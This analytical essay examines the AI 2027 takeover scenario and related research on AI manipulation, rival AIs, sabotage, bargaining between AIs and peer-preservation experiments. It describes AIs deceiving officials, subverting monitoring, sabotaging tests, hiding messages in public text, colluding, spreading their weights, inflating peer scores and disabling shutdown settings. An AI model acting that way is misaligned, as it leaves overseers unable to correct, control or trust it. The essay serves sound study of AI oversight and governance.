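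The closest match to Agent-5 is an adviser with a hidden aim. In *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation* (Sabour, Liu and colleagues, 2025), 233 people consulted an AI about imaginary purchases or personal problems. Each decision had one good option and three bad ones, and some of the AIs were secretly instructed to promote a bad one. On personal problems, participants switched to a bad option in about 42% of cases with these AIs and 13% with a neutral one. For purchases, the rates were about 60% and roughly a third. *The AI steered them wrong and they still called it helpful* (Nonalgorithmic, 2026) reports that the study's final version found five- to eightfold higher odds of preferring the worse option.

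At least three quarters of the people these AIs advised still called them helpful. Some of the AIs were also told to use psychological tactics. In the shopping scenarios, 29% of participants noticed signs of an ulterior motive when the AI used such tactics, compared with 13% when it only had the hidden aim. The tactics hardly increased the number of bad choices, so a hidden aim and ordinary-sounding advice were enough to sway people. But choosing a fitness tracker in an imaginary shop takes little thought, and participants had nobody else to ask.

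Warning people helps if the warning is specific. In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026), some participants read beforehand that the chatbot would try to persuade them and saw its exact instructions. The chatbot then influenced their views less on all 60 policies tested, while a simple label had little effect. OpenBrain could publish Agent-5's instructions too, but its staff don't know the goal that Agent-4 gave it. The notice would therefore omit what readers most need to know.

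### Who could check the adviser

Unlike the participants in these experiments, a general can ask other people. The United States has 18 intelligence organizations, and allies such as Britain and Japan have their own. Anyone can buy commercial satellite photographs of Chinese factories. If Agent-5 exaggerated the threat, one of these sources should contradict it, much as satellite photographs disproved the missile gap.

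In the scenario, Agent-5 would process the intelligence too. AI 2027 suggests that it could outperform the nearly one million people who now help with this, at far lower cost. If five independent agencies each have a 30% chance of noticing an exaggeration, the chance that at least one notices is 83%. If all five rely on Agent-5, that chance falls close to zero. The general would still receive five reports, and their agreement would reassure him even though they all came from one source.

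This answer does not fully fit the timeline, because human analysts were presumably still doing much of the intelligence work when the generals first heard about China's weapons. AI 2027 does not explain why none of the analysts objected. Perhaps their superiors, who had depended on Agent-5 since the winter, overruled them, or perhaps the warning was largely accurate and the analysts agreed with it.

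How useful the satellites are depends on the weapon. In 1961 a Soviet missile needed a large, fixed launch site, which a camera could find. Hypersonic missiles and interceptors also need test ranges and launchers, so an adviser that invented hundreds of them would run a real risk of being caught. Satellites are less useful for checking claims about small drones, which can come from a factory that looks like any other, or a plan for a nuclear first strike, which exists mostly on computers. Agent-5 warns about all of these, and satellites are least able to check the warnings that would frighten a general most.

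Allies are a better check than satellites only if they don't rely on the same AI. OpenBrain has released Agent-5 to the public by mid-2028, and an ally's analysts would be tempted to use it for the same reasons as everyone else. Rendall and colleagues think that even without deliberate deception, the risk of miscalculation could be especially high when officials in a crisis have little time to assess huge streams of AI-generated data.

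A government could preserve an independent check at modest cost by giving some analysts the raw photographs and intercepts, barring them from using Agent-5, and requiring their estimate before anyone sees the AI's. These analysts would be slower than the AI and less accurate on most questions, so their funding would be at risk in every budget review. In the story, officials who refuse to use Agent-5 come to be seen as outdated and lose out to rivals who use it. The dissenting analysts of 1960 were better protected because the Army and Navy paid their salaries and had their own reasons to want a lower estimate.

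## Would a rival's AI expose the takeover or join it?

Rivalry could also protect people. American generals may not want to hear that Agent-5, an adviser that has served them well, is disloyal. But if it is, China has a strong reason to announce it, because American officials who believed the warning would shut down their best AI.

In AI 2027, China has both the motive and the means to expose the takeover. Its leader already fears misalignment when he offers a pause in November 2027. A few months later, according to Kokotajlo and colleagues, only DeepCent-2 really understands what is happening in the United States. It is much less capable than Agent-5, but it sees that Agent-5 is doing what it would do itself if it had the chance. Agent-5 has subverted OpenBrain's systems for monitoring it but does not control DeepCent-2, so the Chinese AI is the best source of evidence against it.

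If Beijing asked DeepCent-2 how it recognized the takeover plan, though, a full answer would reveal that DeepCent-2 had a similar one.

### A true warning that fails

China never accuses Agent-5 in the race ending. In the slowdown ending, the United States warns China about China's own AI, DeepCent-2. By June 2028 the American AI, Safer-4, is loyal and strongly suspects that DeepCent-2 is only pretending to be loyal. At a summit, American diplomats tell the Chinese that their AI is probably misaligned and offer to prove it if they can examine its weights. The warning is true, but the Chinese leaders suspect a trick and refuse.

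The Americans then offer a set of tests for China to run in its own datacenters. Older Chinese models build and run them, and DeepCent-2 passes. The American diplomats suggest that DeepCent-2 sabotaged the tests and ask how long it has been in charge of security at those datacenters, but the talks make no progress.

In a footnote, Kokotajlo and colleagues consider whether American officials could show they were sincere by repeating the warning while connected to an excellent lie detector, which the AIs might be able to build. But China would not trust an American lie detector, and DeepCent-2 might have tampered with a Chinese one.

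Beijing's suspicion is reasonable, because the United States would like China to switch off its best AI whether or not that AI is loyal. Suppose China's leader thinks there is a 30% chance that DeepCent-2 is disloyal, and that the Americans would call it disloyal 90% of the time if it were and 60% of the time if it weren't. Hearing the accusation should raise his estimate only to 39%.

Refusing to share the weights is reasonable too. Chatham House, a British foreign policy institute, judges that the real China cannot accept checks that give outsiders access to confidential weights and training processes. After Chinese spies stole Agent-2, the scenario's American government would surely refuse such checks as well.

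The tests failed because China ran them on computers that DeepCent-2 guarded, a problem that governments could do more about. Running tests that both countries had agreed on years earlier, in a small datacenter that no recent AI had touched, would have made the result more convincing. A superintelligence might still recognize a test and behave well until it was over.

### Sabotage

A state that cannot persuade its rival can try sabotage. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang describe a standoff called mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. If one state seems close to an AI that would let it dominate the others, the others sabotage its project, first with cyberattacks and then, if necessary, with attacks on its datacenters. The threat of sabotage makes each state hold back. Sabotage could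 stop a disloyal AI as well as an ambitious government, and it would work even if nobody believed a warning.

AI 2027 includes some of this. In the slowdown ending, China considers in December 2027 whether to go to war if it cannot get a mutual slowdown, and Kokotajlo and colleagues cite the MAIM proposal at that point. American cyberattacks, together with the precautions China takes against them, also slow DeepCent by about 25% in December and 40% by February. At 40%, three months of research takes five, which is a useful delay but does not prevent DeepCent from building DeepCent-2.

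Critics disagree about whether states would carry out such threats and whether anyone should want them to. Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, note that estimates of the likelihood of preventive conflict vary dramatically, from Hendrycks and his co-authors at the high end to Burdette and colleagues at the low end. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, treats a world of mutual sabotage as one of several possible futures and finds its risk of catastrophe unacceptable. It rejects every future except one in which governments build the ability to halt dangerous AI work and then use it.

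MAIM also depends on timing and loyal saboteurs. Bombing a datacenter can stop a training run, but by mid-2028 Agent-5 has finished training and is advising much of the American government. A Chinese attack would need DeepCent-2, China's best hacker and strategist, which by then has made its own deal with Agent-5.

### The bargain and Consensus-1

In the race ending, DeepCent-2 joins the takeover. Its goals differ somewhat from Agent-5's, but in early 2028 the two agree to support each other's interests against humans. Each then urges its own government to arm, and the buildup gives both AIs factories and weapons.

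In 2029, after long debates in which AIs advise both sides, the two governments agree to end the buildup. As the central term, the AIs propose replacing themselves with a single successor, Consensus-1, whose goal would be for America, China and everyone else to flourish. The two AIs jointly design it and its hardware. International monitors watch the United States replace every chip that runs Agent-5, and China does much the same with its own AI.

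The deal is really a compromise between the two AIs to avoid fighting each other, though people take it for a peace treaty and it does end the arms race. Their successor, Consensus-1, inherits the goals of both, and no rival AI is left to expose it. The inspections help complete the takeover, because inspectors can confirm which AI a chip runs but not what its goals are.

Replacing the chips also lets two parties that do not trust each other keep a promise. Kokotajlo and colleagues explain in an appendix that a side that cheats partway through has to fight its own new chips as well as the other side. Suppose each side has 100 units of computing power and has replaced 30% of it. The cheating side has 70 units left and faces 130, made up of 30 of its own and 100 of its rival's. After only 10% has been replaced, it has 90 units against 110, and a bold cheat might accept those odds. The two sides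 can shorten this dangerous early period by replacing the most important chips first. Later on, a secret datacenter would not help much, since most of the country's own computers would be used to search for it.

### Why the AIs would rather deal than fight

James Fearon, the political scientist who doubts that AI could defeat nuclear deterrence, asked in *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995) why states ever fight. War harms both sides, so both should do better by dividing the stakes peacefully.

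His reasoning applies to the two AIs. Suppose everything they are competing for, mostly resources in space, is worth 1. If Agent-5 would win a war with probability 0.7, and war does 0.2 of damage to each AI, then war is worth 0.7 − 0.2 = 0.5 to Agent-5 and 0.3 − 0.2 = 0.1 to DeepCent-2. Any split that gives Agent-5 between 0.5 and 0.9 is better than war for both. The width of this range, 0.4, is the total damage to the two AIs, so a more destructive war leaves more room for a deal.

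Fearon gave three reasons why states might fight anyway. They may be unable to divide what they want, they may misjudge each other's strength because both have reason to bluff, or they may be unable to trust each other to keep a deal. Space is easy to divide, but misjudgment is a more serious problem. If Agent-5 put its chance of winning at 0.95 and DeepCent-2 put Agent-5's chance at 0.5, Agent-5 would demand at least 0.75 and DeepCent-2 would concede at most 0.7, so they would fight.

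Trust is probably the hardest problem, because Agent-5 is improving so fast. Suppose that in a year it would win a war with probability 0.95. War would then be worth −0.15 to DeepCent-2 (0.05 − 0.2), and Agent-5 could break the deal and take everything. If DeepCent-2 expects this, it should fight now, while war is still worth 0.1, or expose Agent-5 while it can. Patell and Guest cite Robert Powell, another political scientist, for the general result that a shift in power can cause a war even when both sides know everything about each other.

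AI 2027 does not explain why Agent-5 keeps its agreement with DeepCent-2. The two AIs make the agreement in early 2028, but Consensus-1 cannot enforce anything until 2029, and in the meantime Agent-5 is by far the stronger. The arms race may be part of the reason. It gives DeepCent-2 its own missiles, drones and factories, so Agent-5 would still suffer serious losses in a war with it, even as Agent-5 gets smarter. On this reading, the buildup protects the two AIs from each other and also makes both stronger against people.

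### What could break the bargain

The bargain needs a hidden channel, a way to enforce promises, and no better offer from the humans.

It would be very hard to stop the two countries' AIs from communicating. In the slowdown ending, DeepCent-2 contacts Safer-4 behind its government's back and admits its disloyalty in a way it can deny, perhaps using euphemisms in text it writes for the public. To prevent this, each country would have to stop its AI from reading anything the other country's AI had written. The governments also bring the AIs together themselves at the June summit, where some American delegates wear earpieces for Safer-4's advice and the Chinese consult DeepCent-2 on laptops, so the AIs effectively run both sides of the negotiation.

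People have much more control over enforcement, because Consensus-1 needs new chips that governments have to approve. Governments could insist on a treaty that works without a new AI, such as one based on mutual inspections, as in AI 2040. The two AIs would then need another way to hold each other to their private deal.

DeepCent-2 must also prefer the bargain to betraying Agent-5. Suppose the bargain is worth 0.3 to DeepCent-2. If it exposed Agent-5 and the Americans believed the warning, they would shut Agent-5 down, and DeepCent-2 would become the world's leading AI, which might be worth 0.8 to it. If the Americans did not believe the warning, DeepCent-2 would have made an enemy of Agent-5 and could expect only the 0.1 it would get from a war. DeepCent-2 would then do better by exposing Agent-5 if the Americans were more than about 29% likely to believe the warning.

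In mid-2028, US leaders are probably much less likely than that to stop using Agent-5, since they depend on it and expect China to lie. Governments could make this more likely by agreeing in advance on what evidence would make them stop using an AI. DeepCent-2 would then have a selfish reason to supply the evidence without being offered anything in return. If the US stopped using Agent-5, a disloyal Chinese AI would be in the lead, so there would still be danger. But people would have one less hostile superintelligence to deal with and an excellent reason to examine DeepCent-2.

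People could also offer DeepCent-2 a reward. If it wanted to do research among distant stars, they could grant that without giving up much that anyone alive would miss. But it would have to believe they would keep their promise once they no longer needed its help. If it thought there was only a 40% chance of that, they would have to promise it 75% of everything to match a guaranteed 30% for joining the takeover. In the race ending, people also don't know there is a competing bargain.

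In the slowdown ending, the US makes a successful deal with China's disloyal AI, DeepCent-2. The American AI, Safer-4, offers DeepCent-2 the smaller part of space, and DeepCent-2 accepts. It even agrees to let Safer-4 overthrow the Chinese government in exchange for a few percent more. Safer-4 reports the whole discussion to the White House, while DeepCent-2 tells Beijing only about the peace treaty. The US can make this deal because Safer-4 is loyal and at least as capable as DeepCent-2, so it can negotiate the terms and help design the enforcement. In the race ending, neither government has such an AI.

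### More than two AIs

The AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026) makes two main changes to AI 2027. In its version, OpenBrain has two strong American competitors only a month behind, and Agent-4 fights back when people try to shut it down.

In this scenario, a rival's AI helps expose the disloyal one. After a leaked memo raises doubts about Agent-4, the President orders it and Elara-3, an AI from the competitor Elaris Labs, to test each other. They run hundreds of tests in a week, searching each other's memories and watching for sabotage. Elara-3, which is loyal, grows more confident that Agent-4 is disloyal. But Agent-4 has removed the most damaging evidence from its logs, and it draws attention to Elara-3's most suspicious actions. Human experts find the results ambiguous but still judge Agent-4 more likely than not to be misaligned, and the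 President orders OpenBrain to shut it down.

This works better than the warning at the June summit because one government has authority over both companies. It can demand both AIs' records, and if it shuts one down, it still has the other. In the slowdown ending, China would have had to give up its only superintelligence on the word of an enemy.

Rivalry between countries then helps Agent-4 survive. Agent-4 had already let Chinese hackers steal a copy and had allied with China's AI, Deep-1, which is also disloyal. It now spreads its weights across the internet and tells foreign leaders that the United States shut it down for refusing to serve American dominance. More than a dozen countries, including Russia, India and Brazil, start using it rather than depend on the Americans. As tensions rise, many countries let it choose targets for their drones and missiles.

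In December, after an Iranian drone attack on an Elaris datacenter, Agent-4 and the Chinese AI, now called Deep-2, offer Elara-3 a deal. The deal leads to another Consensus-1.

| | Race ending | Slowdown ending | Several competing AIs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loyal AI in the bargain | None | Safer-4 | Elara-3 |
| Disloyal AIs | Agent-5, DeepCent-2 | DeepCent-2 | Agent-4, Deep-2 |
| Who knows the real terms | No government | The White House | The White House |
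| Division of space | Between the disloyal AIs | Mostly to Safer-4 | 50% Deep-2, 25% Agent-4, 25% Elara-3 |
| What happens to people | Almost all die | They survive | They survive |

The 25% share of space looks too small by Fearon's arithmetic. The disloyal AIs put their chance of taking over at only 10%. If the American side would win the other 90% of the time, it should accept that share only if its losses from fighting would equal at least 65% of everything at stake. The AI Futures Project explains that Elara-3 hates the death and destruction of a war and would rather accept less than risk losing everything. An AI that cares about people may therefore get worse terms for them than its strength would justify.

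Having more AIs makes it more likely that at least one is loyal. If each AI independently had a 30% chance of being loyal, the chance that at least one was loyal would be 51% with two AIs and 76% with four. But AIs from companies that use similar methods are likely to fail in similar ways, and in both scenarios China steals an American model. The scenario's lead author says Elara-3 is loyal in the story partly because he is more optimistic about alignment than the rest of the team. Kokotajlo finds the scenario a bit too fast and too optimistic, though he has seen similar events quite often in tabletop exercises.

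### Whether today's models protect one another

Researchers have begun to test whether real models side with one another against their users. In *Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models*, Potter and colleagues (2026) gave eight models office tasks in which following instructions would lead to the loss of another AI. In one task, the model had to grade a peer whose work was below the company's passing mark. In another, it had to clear files from a server that held the peer's weights.

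All eight models, including GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, misbehaved to protect a peer AI, at rates of up to 99%. They inflated its scores, disabled the shutdown setting, followed the rules only when they thought someone was watching, or copied its weights to another server. They did this more for peers that had cooperated with them before, but also for some that had not. Dawn Song, the Berkeley computer scientist who led the research, points out in Fortune's *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models* (2026) that nobody had told the models to protect anyone. The article also mentions Google DeepMind researchers who attribute much of the earlier evidence of AIs protecting themselves to the wording of the prompts.

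Some features of the experiment could have encouraged the behavior. The fictional company was called OpenBrain, so a model familiar with AI 2027 might have recognized the name and acted out a story about rebellious AI. The prompt also told the model that it did not need permission to complete its task. The same group's follow-up, *Frontier models resist the shutdown of other models*, tested versions with real company names, without the statement about permission, and with peers from other model families. It also reproduced the behavior in Gemini CLI and OpenCode, two tools that programmers use.

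*Peer preservation in LLMs*, an independent replication on five of the models, confirmed the direction of the effect in most scenarios but not its size. The rates for GPT-5.2 and Claude Haiku 4.5 were within 10 percentage points of the originals, while those for Gemini 3 Flash differed by more than 20. When the replicators replaced the AI peer with a human employee who would be fired for a low score, the four models they tested protected the person about as much as the AI. So the models may be reluctant to harm any colleague, and do not seem to have a special loyalty to other AIs.

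DeepCent-2 has a very different motive, since it protects Agent-5 in exchange for a share of the future. The experiments are more relevant to the idea of using one AI to inspect another. If a government asks its own AI to grade a suspect one, the grade could be too generous even if the two AIs have never made a deal.

A real incident comes closer to collusion. In July 2026, according to Greenblatt (2026), about 1,200 OpenAI agents in separate test environments used an unauthorized message board to help one another cheat, and 700 of them joined an attack on the AI company Hugging Face. Nobody had given them a way to communicate, so current AIs can clearly find hidden channels. But all the agents came from one company and had the same goal, so the incident is weak evidence about whether AIs with conflicting goals, built by rival states, could make and keep a deal.

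### Two governments with the same worry

The real American and Chinese governments agreed at a summit in Beijing in May 2026 to start talks on AI safety, as Chow (2026) reports in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*. Former American officials told him that Washington could learn a good deal about China's progress and vulnerabilities from such talks. In September, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent proposed that the countries alert each other to dangerous AI incidents, but he kept chip export controls out of the discussion, according to *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026).

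Presidents Trump and Xi met in Washington later that week but signed no formal AI agreement, as Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) note in *Before the first AI crisis*. Their governments agreed to set up a communication channel and hold a dialogue, with a round in November, according to a Reuters report summarized in Slashdot's *China and the US Say They've Agreed to Start Talks About AI* (2026). On November 10 Bessent said that Trump had directed a dialogue on superintelligence. EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Plan AI Incident Channel for Advanced Models* (2026) reports that it would cover how to assess advanced models before deployment and maintain human oversight.

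Bessent wants a channel through which each side can quickly warn the other about serious incidents involving its models. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) points out that neither government has said publicly who would staff the channel or what would happen after a warning. In AI 2027, such a channel might be useful in October 2027, when OpenBrain has evidence against Agent-4. It would do little about Agent-5, because by then American officials think nothing is wrong. China could use the channel to accuse Agent-5, but that would not make the accusation more believable.

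A state can also try to make its rival less afraid. Patell and Guest consider how the United States could convince its adversaries that it would not threaten their survival even if AI gave it the power to do so. It could make breaking its word harmful to itself, for example by making public promises that would damage its reputation if it broke them. It could also take steps that would make threatening its adversaries' survival very difficult or impossible. Patell and Guest call these steps "foreclosure guarantees". They claim only that this approach deserves comparison with other ways to prevent a war.

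Patell and Guest identify two obstacles, which would also apply to anyone who offered DeepCent-2 a deal in exchange for its cooperation. First, a penalty that looks large today might look trivial to a country that AI had made overwhelmingly powerful. Second, intentions can change, since the next president may not feel bound by this one's promises. They think it would be very hard to reassure an adversary who was certain that the United States would gain such power. But an adversary with realistic doubts might need only a little more confidence to decide against an attack.

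The promise would have to cover private companies too, because foreign governments may not distinguish them from the state. Chinese military researchers, for example, treated AlphaGo, Google DeepMind's program that plays the board game Go, as a sign of American power.

A government's restraint does not bind a disloyal AI, however. Patell and Guest suggest writing respect for other countries' sovereignty into the document that sets out how an AI should behave. OpenBrain has such a document in AI 2027, but Agent-4 follows its principles only as far as they serve its own goals. Chinese leaders would have good reason to fear Agent-5 even if they were completely convinced of the President's good intentions.
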